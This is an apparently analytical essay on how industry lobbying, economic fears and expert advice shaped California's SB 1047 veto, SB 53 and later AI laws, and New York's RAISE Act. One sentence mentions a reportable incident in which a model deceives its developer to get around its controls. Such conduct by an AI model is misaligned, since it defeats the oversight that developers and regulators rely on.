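Newsom's veto message criticised SB 1047 for concentrating on the largest developers, and SB 53 does the same. GovTech reports that SB 53's disclosure duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small company with a dangerous specialised model can still avoid them. Newsom had also said that SB 1047 neglected how people use a model, and SB 53 does not focus on that either.

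The biggest change in SB 53 was that it dropped the liability for catastrophes that SB 1047 would have created. According to Jacobin, liability was what the industry most wanted to avoid. Newsom had not criticised it in his veto message, and had even called for "severe consequences for bad actors", while the part of SB 1047 he said he objected to remained in the new law.

This is the best evidence in the comparison that Newsom's published reasons weren't the ones that mattered most. It is weaker evidence that lobbying decided the veto, because Newsom may have disliked liability out of fear for California's economy or because he agreed with Li, and left liability out of a message meant to sound friendly to regulation. Some of his other complaints are also less serious when applied to a weaker bill, since strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large model burden a developer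 more when it can be sued than when it must publish a document.

Newsom's other decisions suggest that he himself prefers disclosure to stronger duties. In 2025 he signed a bill requiring chatbot operators to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have a plan for responding when someone mentions suicide. He then vetoed one that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes both bills. In 2023, before SB 1047 existed, he had vetoed a requirement for human operators in heavy self-driving vehicles. So lobbyists in 2024 may have been urging a decision he was already inclined to make. White and Korte called the veto one of his least surprising of the year.

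### What money explains

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53 in 2025, shortly after Meta provided $20 million that summer for candidates who favour fewer AI regulations. If more industry money meant fewer AI laws, he should have been less likely to sign in 2025 than in 2024. However, Meta's money probably put little pressure on him, because it was for the 2026 elections, when he could not run again. It was also not aimed specifically at SB 53.

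More plausibly, donors and lobbyists helped set a limit on what Newsom would accept, and SB 53 fell within it. This fits the removal of SB 1047's liability provisions, Anthropic's warmer support and Meta's approval after the signing. It also explains why Newsom, with the same friendships, vetoed one bill and signed the other a year later. But a governor worried about jobs and tax revenue would have set a similar limit without hearing from a donor. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry behind the state's largest swings in income tax revenue.

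Industry money also doesn't explain some of Newsom's decisions. In 2024 he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, although Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta and Google, opposed it. He had earlier signed a children's privacy law, and when another technology trade group sued over it, he complained directly to technology executives, according to the Los Angeles Times. Anyone who attributes the SB 1047 veto to money has to explain why large companies won on that bill when they lost on others. Perhaps AI investors cared more about it, or the public was paying less attention.

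Newsom might have signed SB 1047 if nobody had lobbied against it. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's liability provisions, which makes this a serious possibility. But his earlier vetoes and long-standing concern for the industry make it at least as plausible that he would have vetoed SB 1047 anyway.

### Ambition, experts and Washington

Newsom's presidential ambitions could explain both decisions. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for someone considering a run for the White House. A year later, SB 53, which major developers could accept, let him claim national leadership on AI without the same risk of angering donors. Five days before signing it, he criticised federal inaction on AI in a conversation with Bill Clinton, according to the Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating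 AI Safety Measures* (2025).

Political ambition is a weak explanation for the veto because it could also have explained a signature. Had Newsom signed SB 1047, people could have said that he wanted credit for a popular bill with Hollywood's support. The narrower explanation that he vetoed it partly to deny Wiener a victory is even weaker. He gave Wiener a victory a year later by signing SB 53, when Wiener was still an ambitious politician from the same city, so this explanation works only if the rivalry mattered less by then.

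Expert advice explains more about SB 53's form. The law includes the transparency requirements and whistleblower protections that the working group recommended. The group's report gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a successor to a bill he had vetoed. But he chose the group's leaders, so its advice was not wholly independent of his views. The group also recommended independent evaluation of AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, but SB 53 doesn't require audits. The advice can't explain why legislators followed it on disclosure but not on audits. Leading researchers also disagreed publicly about SB 1047 in 2024, so Newsom could have found expert support for either signing or vetoing it.

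Congress had passed no frontier safety law before either decision, so federal inaction alone can't explain the change. Wiener had already complained of "Congress's continuing paralysis" in 2024, Roll Call (2024) reported. By 2025, some in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed moratorium could have made any new California AI law unenforceable for ten years, and its defeat in the Senate on 1 July 2025 made SB 53 more worth signing. The Trump administration and leading Republicans still wanted a pause on state AI laws when Newsom signed, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). That gave Newsom, a Democrat with national ambitions, another reason to act. These events help explain why he signed a safety law in 2025, but they didn't require him to prefer transparency to liability, and his reasons for signing this particular law lie in California.

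### Two laws that OpenAI and Anthropic supported

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more AI bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for outside organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. Developers don't have to use the SB 813 framework. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, called the laws a "first step" toward a system in which more audits are required or expected.

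Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reported that Anthropic endorsed both bills in August and OpenAI endorsed them in the hours before the signing. These endorsements don't show whether the companies influenced Newsom or he already agreed with them. Distinguishing the two depends on what each company wanted beforehand and whether the bills changed in that direction.

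Anthropic had argued for third-party testing since March 2024. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, calling for mandatory tests and for the government to be able to block the release of models that failed. SB 813 fell far short of that. OpenAI said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments. Both companies had also supported Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits of large developers. Judging by their public positions, it is hard to blame these two companies for California's framework being voluntary, though their private lobbying might have differed.

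The influence of trade groups is easier to trace. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups had opposed AB 1405 in a letter complaining that AI auditors lacked professional standards and proper oversight. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took this as a sign that California needed a framework for auditors before it could require audits. Legislators then began to build one through SB 813 and AB 1405. The Chamber also objected to a proposed seven-member commission that would set standards for the whole industry. According to McNerney's summary of the signed law, a state agency runs the framework with help from working groups, which suggests that legislators at least partly addressed that objection.

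These changes may reflect influence, but the Chamber's point about auditors was also reasonable. OpenAI's endorsement came after the legislature had passed both bills, so it cannot have changed their text or any legislator's vote. At most, it reassured the governor, whose own experts had already recommended independent evaluation.

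## How safety bills were weakened on the way to becoming law

Opponents who can't stop a bill can still ask legislators to change it. Scott Wiener cut back SB 1047 shortly before its final votes in August 2024, and SB 53 lost several of its stricter provisions in the weeks before it passed. In New York, Governor Hochul had most of the RAISE Act rewritten after the legislature had approved it. The official texts show what each bill lost, but it is harder to establish who wanted the cuts and whether money influenced them.

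### What Wiener cut from SB 1047

Wiener's amendments of 15 August 2024 made two large changes. KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) reported that he removed the California attorney general's proposed power to sue a developer for negligent safety practices before any catastrophe had happened, so a developer would be liable only if its model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. He also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned state body that would have received developers' safety plans. Developers would send them to the attorney general instead, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

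A smaller amendment replaced criminal penalties for lying to the authorities with civil ones, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

Both large changes addressed objections from Anthropic. The company had complained that the new division would issue prescriptive guidance, backed by enforcement before any harm had occurred, which it considered too inflexible for such a young technology, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's AI regulation* quotes Wiener as saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, though not everything it wanted.

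The amendments made the bill stricter on one point by letting an existing state agency set binding requirements for auditors. The division's guidance for auditors had not been mandatory, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anthropic still disliked this change. The final bill also kept a Board of Frontier Models and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Its penalties ran up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offence and 30% for later ones.

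Anthropic's requests clearly ended up in the bill, but this is little evidence of the influence of money. The company made its case in writing and could offer its public support, which was valuable to a senator with few industry allies. The scientist Gary Marcus told KQED that the bill had been "watered down". Even after the changes, most of the companies and investors that had opposed the bill still did, and Newsom vetoed it.

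### The last weeks of SB 53

Legislative documents rarely explain why a bill changed, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists more than a dozen changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can now only recommend such changes to the legislature.

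The main duties apply to fewer companies than Wiener had planned. In July 2025 the bill covered developers with more than $100 million in yearly revenue. By 2 September the threshold was $500 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

Legislators also limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases in which somebody is harmed. If hackers steal a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves), the developer has to report the theft only if it results in death or injury. A thief may be able to remove the model's safeguards, so an early report could be much more useful than a late one.

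The changes to the whistleblower provisions excluded the most people. San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, compared the drafts of 2 and 5 September and found dozens of altered lines. Earlier drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but the final law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not protect outside auditors and "red-teamers", who test models by trying to make them misbehave.

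San Francisco Public Press also argues that the law mostly protects people who speak up after harm has occurred. The committee describes a broader law, which protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk or has broken the law's disclosure rules. That is a high bar, but an employee could meet it before anyone was hurt.

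Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about whistleblowers because they feared for their trade secrets and reputations. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Wiener said he could not remember the details of the late amendments, and his office would not say who had been involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct correspondence with Wiener, citing the exemption for legislators' records.

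Expert advice does not explain the narrower whistleblower protection any better than it explains the missing audits, because Newsom's working group had wanted contractors and third parties covered too. On both points legislators moved toward the companies' position, so industry pressure is the most likely cause. Newsom may also have contributed, since Wiener needed his signature and Newsom had already vetoed one of his bills.

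The industry groups did not get everything they wanted. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built an influential model. The working group had made the same point, yet legislators raised the revenue threshold. The groups also failed to win 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They thanked Wiener for his amendments but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further.

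### The RAISE Act in three versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with SB 53's language almost word for word, according to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, which relied on two unnamed people who had read the proposal. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported the same from its own sources.

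The table compares the bill as passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) with Hochul's reported proposal and the chapter amendment (New York State Senate, 2026), whose text takes effect in January 2027.

| Clause | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
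| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Incidents to report | Events showing an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly after harm | Mostly after harm |
| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would reduce the risk, and testing "in detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" risks | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" risks |
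| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No such clause | No such clause |
| New state office with power to make rules | None | None | In the Department of Financial Services |

The clause on smaller models concerned knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a cheaper one with similar abilities. The sponsors included it so that the law would apply to companies such as DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way.

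City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) credits legislators with restoring the 72-hour deadline, the more detailed safety plans and a dedicated office. Developers also have to report an incident when they reasonably believe it has occurred, whereas Hochul's proposal would have required a report only once they were certain.

The 72-hour reporting deadline is weaker than it looks because the final law changes what counts as an incident. The sponsors kept the deadline but accepted California's definition, as San Francisco Public Press (2026) pointed out. The June bill would have required a report of stolen weights whenever the theft gave evidence of increased risk. A spokesman for Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Alex Bores, said they wrote the clause that way "to close a loophole", which the final law reopens. The final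 law requires a report before anyone is hurt only when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls and thereby raises the risk of a catastrophe.

Some of the final text is stricter than the June bill. It uses California's threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, while the June bill required at least 100. Developers must publish a report with each new model, and large ones must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The June bill also let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to stop, but the final law's section on violations provides only for fines. Without that power or the release ban, the act gives New York no direct way to keep a dangerous model off the market.

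### Scoring the RAISE Act

Preference attainment, the method that compares a final law with what each side asked for, can put a number on these changes. It requires an assumption about what the industry wanted. Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York technology companies, had said it wanted the bill to look more like California's law, so suppose that SB 53's text was the industry's ideal. Each clause can then get a score for how far the final law moved from the June bill to the California text:

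score = (|California − June| − |California − final|) ÷ |California − June|

The maximum penalty for a first violation started $9 million above California's and ended equal to it, so its score is ($9 million − 0) ÷ $9 million, or 100%. For repeat violations, the gap shrank from $29 million to $2 million, which gives a score of 93%. The two scores average about 97%.

Scoring the clauses without numbers takes judgement. The revenue test, the release ban, the definition of an incident and the distillation clause moved all the way from the June bill to California's law, so they score 100%. The 72-hour deadline did not move and scores zero. The safety plan gets 50% here because its final wording is firmer than California's but no longer requires protections that would reduce the risk. The formula can't score the new office because neither the June bill nor California's law had one, so the gap between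 them is zero.

| How the clauses count | Industry's score |
|---|---|
| Seven clauses, equal weight | 78% |
| Release ban counts for half the total | 87% |
| Reporting deadline counts for half the total | 46% |
| Equal weight, with the new office added as a full loss (−100%) | 56% |
| Only the revenue test counts | 100% |

The revenue test in the last row would suit a developer with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, is thought to be doing large training runs without selling anything, so the test could exempt it from most of the law. Google and OpenAI gain nothing directly from the test and would presumably care more about penalties and the release ban. An advocate who thinks early warnings matter most might give the incident definition the most weight and conclude that the sponsors lost badly, even though they kept their deadline.

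The measured gain also depends on which outcome is treated as the industry's ideal. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, two other trade groups, asked Hochul to veto the bill. If the ideal is no penalty at all, the industry's gain on first violations falls to 90%. The two groups also failed to keep New York from having a law.

Hochul proposed the California text herself, so by this measure she was exactly as successful as the trade groups.

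### The campaign in New York

Bores gave the affected AI companies two drafts of the bill in 2024, the second in December, before he introduced it. Some replied with detailed comments, he told Transformer for its article *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He said Californian venture capital groups had declined to suggest edits and then spent money to kill the bill.

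The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025. From June, it also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Google showed the group's ads about the act more than six million times. Once the act needed only the governor's approval, some of the group's Facebook ads gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor.

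Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill, and she was raising money for her 2026 re-election campaign. On 3 October Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her at a Manhattan restaurant. AI experts and engineers attended, and the event raised nearly $250,000. She later travelled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Ron Conway, who opposed the bill and backed Leading the Future, and from Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. San Francisco Public Press (2026) describes both events, citing The New York Times.

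Hochul sent legislators her rewrite in the second week of December. The same week, a super PAC in the Leading the Future network released its first ad against Bores's congressional campaign, attacking him for writing the RAISE Act. One person who had read Hochul's proposal told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Her spokeswoman, Kristin Devoe, replied, "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions," and said the governor judges bills on their merits.

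The timing gives that gut reaction little support. Hochul's staff probably started drafting a replacement for the whole bill before the advertisement appeared, so the advertisement is unlikely to have caused the replacement. The group had announced weeks earlier that it intended to defeat Bores, and that could still have worried her. But Bores was the target, and nobody quoted in these reports describes a threat against Hochul.

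It is also hard to establish that donors simply bought changes to the bill's text, because both sides raised money for Hochul. If donations decided the matter, supporters could reasonably have expected something for their $250,000. David Dayen of The American Prospect reports a cynical suggestion from his sources that Hochul left the bill on her desk for months to collect as much as possible from both sides, which might explain the delay but wouldn't explain which side she chose.

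### Who decided New York's text

Dayen thinks the industry got its way on the bill. In his account, Hochul replaced it with language favoured by "the same Big Tech interests" that had held fundraisers for her. San Francisco Public Press also calls the result a demonstration of the power of wealthy industries, and found that the provisions taken from California are about a 95% match with SB 53. It reported that Leading the Future and OpenAI had lobbied Hochul to align the bill with SB 53, so at least part of the industry asked for very nearly what she proposed.

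Some details fit this account poorly. According to Lapowsky's sources, Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. An industry that was dictating the text would also have had no reason to include the new office. Large developers will have to pay its costs and disclose their major owners to it, and it can require further reports.

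Hochul may simply have wanted one standard with California. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in her approval memo that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments addressed her concerns by following California. She also had a political reason to match California's rules. President Trump was promising an executive order that month against differing state AI laws, and matching rules in two large states would weaken the complaint about a patchwork. Newsom boasted in January that New York had "adopted our approach".

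The companies were also asking for a common standard, so this explanation is hard to separate from the previous one. It also doesn't explain why the common standard should be the weaker one. SB 53 doesn't stop other states from going further, and large developers could have met both laws by following the stricter one. Copying California also added little for New Yorkers, since California already required the same companies to publish their safety plans. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the rewritten bill and vetoing it.

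The sponsors say they accepted a weaker bill to get it passed. "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," Gounardes said of the governor's insistence on California's approach. He told San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with the outcome but did not consider the matter closed. Public support gave him surprisingly little bargaining power, although a poll found that 84% of New Yorkers supported the act and 73 of 79 letters to legislators backed it.

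If the legislature had not passed the chapter amendment after Hochul signed in December, the original RAISE Act would have taken effect on 19 March 2026. Gounardes's spokesman said that missing the deadline would mean legislators "are not doing our jobs correctly", and the second chamber passed the amendment on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governors sign many bills relying on promises to amend them, and Hochul could have responded to a broken agreement by vetoing later bills.

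The trade explains why the sponsors accepted Hochul's text, but her reasons for demanding it remain uncertain. The clauses that weakened the RAISE Act most, on incidents, penalties and revenue, came from a California law that legislators had narrowed in response to industry opposition. Hochul therefore adopted concessions made to industry in California, whether or not anyone in New York influenced her.

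If the industry had stayed out of New York alone, Hochul would still have had a ready-made law from another Democratic governor and good reasons to copy it. If it had also stayed out of California, the text she copied would probably have been stronger. The industry's influence on the RAISE Act is therefore easier to demonstrate in Sacramento than in Albany. The documents show the effect of its objections, but not how much its spending added.

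### What the weakened laws still require

Anthropic argued in its letter supporting SB 53 that the bill would turn voluntary practices into legal duties. Several developers already published safety frameworks, but they were free to stop if a competitor did. The company wrote that without a law, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs".

The text partly supports that argument. Both states require large developers to publish a framework and can fine them for breaking it. They also prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The trade groups evidently expected some of these rules to hurt, since they were still complaining in September 2025 about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

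But each developer writes its own framework and can weaken it at any time if it publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days. The Assembly committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. For the smallest company subject to the main duties, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

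New York's law may become stricter without another vote, because its new office can adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, including that developers provide information after a serious incident. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists regulatory oversight, ownership disclosures and penalties among the areas where New York goes beyond California. How much that matters depends on whether a future governor wants the office to write rules and on what those rules require.

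SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the first official summary of incidents reported under it is not due until 1 January 2027. New York's law takes effect that day, and its first summary is due a year later. Developers can withhold trade secrets from what they publish, and both states keep individual incident reports confidential. Outsiders will therefore have to judge much of the laws' effect from anonymous totals and what companies choose to disclose in their frameworks.

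## Economic arguments and threats to leave

Newsom and Hochul signed safety laws that large developers could accept. Lobbying may explain this, but so may the governors' fear of losing jobs, investment and tax revenue. Opponents of SB 1047 warned that engineers and companies would leave California if it became law. Such a warning could influence a governor without any political donations, and a governor might fear those losses even without being warned.

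### How business can influence officials without lobbying

In 1977 the political scientist Charles Lindblom described what he called the privileged position of business. Blokland uses the idea in *Politics is no Match for Business* to explain Tesla's dealings with the government of Brandenburg, the German state where the company opened a factory. Hacker and Pierson (2002) describe how this structural power works in *Business Power and Social Policy*. Companies invest where they expect a profit. If a government makes investment less profitable, companies invest less, people lose jobs, and voters blame the politicians responsible. Politicians expect this, so they avoid policies that might deter investors. Nobody has to organise a campaign, because the pressure comes from thousands of separate investment decisions.

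Lindblom's critics replied that governments often pass laws that business dislikes. Hacker and Pierson accept this and argue that structural power varies. It depends on whether officials believe that companies would invest elsewhere, so businesses that can move easily have more of it. A policy that doesn't threaten profits won't make officials fear losing investment. Where that fear exists, it can lead officials to rule out an option, but it doesn't determine what they do instead, so companies still need lobbyists to shape the details of a law. Hacker and Pierson expect structural power to be greater over state governments than over national ones, because a company can move to another state more easily than abroad.

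Their evidence comes from American social policy before the New Deal of the 1930s, when most attempts at reform took place in the states. Laws that suited employers passed, while laws that would have cost them a lot failed or passed in a very weak form. In 1910 a manufacturers' association surveyed employers and found that 95% favoured automatic compensation for industrial accidents, and states soon began to adopt it. Old-age pensions were likely to be expensive, and by 1929 only six states had pension laws. Those laws left the decision to individual counties, and about 1,000 people nationwide received assistance.

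Official commissions often said they put off reform because they feared economic harm, which supports the structural explanation. But employers also campaigned against pensions, and a historian whom Hacker and Pierson quote blamed the failure on "effective opposition inspired by business organizations".

The two kinds of influence are easier to tell apart in the bank rescues of the 2008 financial crisis. Woll (2016) compared national rescue schemes and concluded that differences in lobbying could not explain why the schemes varied. Banks that did not organise collectively could leave the burden of the rescue to governments. A bank's bargaining power also depended on how much it needed the market. HSBC could bargain strongly with the British government because Britain was a fairly small part of its business, whereas healthy American banks needed the American market too much to defy their regulators.

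If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he feared for California's economy, industry spending did not decide the bill's fate. The industry would still have got its veto because of its wealth, and a strict cap on donations and lobbying would not have saved the bill.

### The warnings

On 21 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote to Scott Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The company also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". OpenAI did not say it would do either itself.

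Fortune (2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz had already published an open letter warning of a "chilling effect" on AI investment and small businesses. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the trade group Chamber of Progress, predicted that the bill would drive tech innovation out of California.

Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, had been more direct, threatening to move his companies to other states in response to California's policies, according to the Los Angeles Times. Yet Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that Musk supported SB 1047, which he called a "tough call".

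On SB 53, OpenAI told Newsom that developers should only have to meet federal standards. Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California bills might unconstitutionally restrict trade between states, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Both arguments were about who should make the rules, and neither depends on companies leaving California.

### Would leaving have helped?

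Wiener reminded OpenAI that the bill would still cover a company that left California but kept doing business there, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas and kept doing business in California would have had the same duties under the bill, plus the cost of the move. Incorporating in another state would not have exempted it either, and would have cost California little, because engineers who stayed would have kept paying state income tax.

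A developer could have escaped the bill by refusing to serve Californians, as Lofgren suggested, but it would have lost many customers. That choice becomes more expensive as other states pass similar laws, and few developers could afford to leave California, New York and Illinois together, given their share of the American market. Frontier developers probably need California's customers and engineers much more than HSBC needed Britain.

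Wiener's reply does not address slower growth, however. If SB 1047 had made frontier AI less profitable, investors might have put less money into it everywhere. California would have lost the most, since it is home to so many of the leading companies. Applying the bill to developers wherever they were based removed a reason to move, but also spread the cost across more of the industry. Even if the threat to leave did not convince Wiener, it could still have stopped the bill by convincing Newsom, who had the power to veto it.

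### What California stood to lose

Technology companies pay many of their employees partly in shares, which California taxes as ordinary income. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises legislators on the budget, estimated in December 2025 that this stock pay accounted for about 10% of the income tax that employers withhold, or roughly $10 billion a year.

The table compares that sum with the income tax total in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Initial Comments on the Governor’s May Revision* (2026) and with the general fund, the state's main account, as given in CalMatters' *Newsom forecasts rosier budget picture as California basks in tech, AI revenues* (2026). The last row covers capital gains, the profits from selling shares and other assets. It is based on the 2025 total in the California Department of Finance's *Revenue Estimates* (2026) and an assumed average tax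 rate of 10%.

| What is compared | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on technology stock pay, against all personal income tax in 2025–26 | $10 billion ÷ $152.4 billion | 6.6% |
| Tax on technology stock pay, against the general fund proposed for 2026–27 | $10 billion ÷ $248.3 billion | 4.0% |
| Tax on all capital gains, against all personal income tax in 2025–26 | ($287 billion × 10%) ÷ $152.4 billion | 19% |

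These shares overstate how much money was at stake in the frontier safety bills. The capital gains include profits on property and on companies outside technology. The 12 companies in the stock-pay estimate include Apple, Nvidia, Intel and PayPal, according to CalMatters (2026). Most of them do not mainly develop frontier models, though Google and Meta are the clearest exceptions. The analyst used public companies' financial filings, so the estimate leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private.

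If one in ten of the workers behind the $10 billion had left, taking a tenth of the stock pay with them, California would have lost about $1 billion a year, or 0.7% of its income tax, plus the tax on their salaries. A stock market crash would cost the state much more. The Department of Finance estimated in May 2026 that a fall of more than 20%, if it lasted through the year, could leave revenue $15 billion to $20 billion below forecast even without a recession. So a governor worried about the budget had more to fear from a law that lowered technology share prices than from a few companies moving away. But the share prices that Mowshowitz checked gave little sign that investors expected SB 1047 to have that effect.

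The budget that Newsom signed in June 2026 shows why a governor might protect this revenue. It relied largely on revenue from the AI boom to delay major cuts to health care, especially for undocumented immigrants, according to CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026).

California's dependence on technology stock pay did not fall between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53, so dependence alone can't explain the two decisions. This pay accounted for 6% of withholding in late 2023, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes*, and for about 10% in both 2024 and 2025. It reached 13% in 2026, when Newsom signed two more AI bills. Fear of economic harm is consistent with these decisions only if the later bills threatened profits less than SB 1047 did. They probably did, since SB 53 created no new liability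 for catastrophes and the 2026 laws left outside assessment voluntary.

### Compliance costs, start-ups and open models

Complying with SB 53 should be cheap for a large developer. Suppose a company hires 20 people at $500,000 each to maintain its safety framework, write reports and investigate incidents. That $10 million would be 2% of revenue for a company just over the law's $500 million threshold, and 0.1% for one with $10 billion in revenue. Several developers already published safety frameworks, so part of that cost would not be new to them. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, but it covers simple matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

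SB 1047's liability provisions could have made it more costly. Chamber of Progress complained that developers would have to certify a model as safe before testing it, and anticipate every harm that users of any app built on it might cause. The bill that reached Newsom instead required "reasonable care", a standard that Dean Ball found unclear. This was a stronger objection than a general complaint about compliance costs, because a developer can budget for paperwork much more easily than for an unknown legal standard.

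Some of the cost of liability, though, is a loss that victims would otherwise bear. If an AI model causes a billion-dollar disaster, liability moves the loss from the victims to the developer. The new costs are legal fees, insurance and any useful products that developers decide not to release for fear of being sued.

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, his office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that the bill's duties would not apply to start-ups developing less powerful models and that it would create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers. These provisions answer part of Andreessen Horowitz's warning, but not Fei-Fei Li's objection about open models, which many start-ups build on. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot supervise it and has little control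 over the risk of being sued when a stranger misuses it. Li's objection is a serious argument against SB 1047 but a weak one against SB 53.

### The cost of different state laws

OpenAI also objected to SB 1047 because it wanted federal rules rather than "a patchwork of state laws". Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made a similar case at a panel in December 2026. Keith reported that he said some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. Schruers also warned that small businesses might withdraw services from states where compliance was too difficult.

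Congress may well need to resolve contradictions like the one over age checks, but a developer can usually comply with all the frontier safety laws by following the strictest rule on each point. These laws also place their heaviest duties on large companies, so they give small businesses little reason to leave a state.

At the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give companies a common standard without weakening the rules. A company that rejected that proposal would be objecting to how strict the rules are rather than how much they vary from state to state.

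CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reported. About $561 billion of that would be additional tax revenue, which he attributes to faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

Those assumptions have to be very strong. If the federal government collects 17 cents in tax on each extra dollar of output, raising $561 billion in revenue requires about $3.3 trillion in extra output. State AI laws would have to reduce American output by about $330 billion a year for ten years. If they reduced it by half as much, the total saving would fall to about $320 billion. If they did not slow adoption at all, only $39 billion would remain.

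Even if the estimate is right about state AI laws in general, it is poor evidence about frontier safety laws. Those laws regulate a few developers, while most of the gains from faster adoption would presumably come from the many businesses that use AI.

### California since SB 53

In May 2026, four months after SB 53 took effect, the Department of Finance named SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies with large workforces in California. Anthropic was still based in San Francisco when it first sold shares to the public in November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic IPO delivers US$1 billion income tax boost to California* (2026) reported that income taxes connected with the sale brought the state $1 billion. That revenue is less than 0.5% of California's annual budget, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a safety law would quickly drive the industry out.

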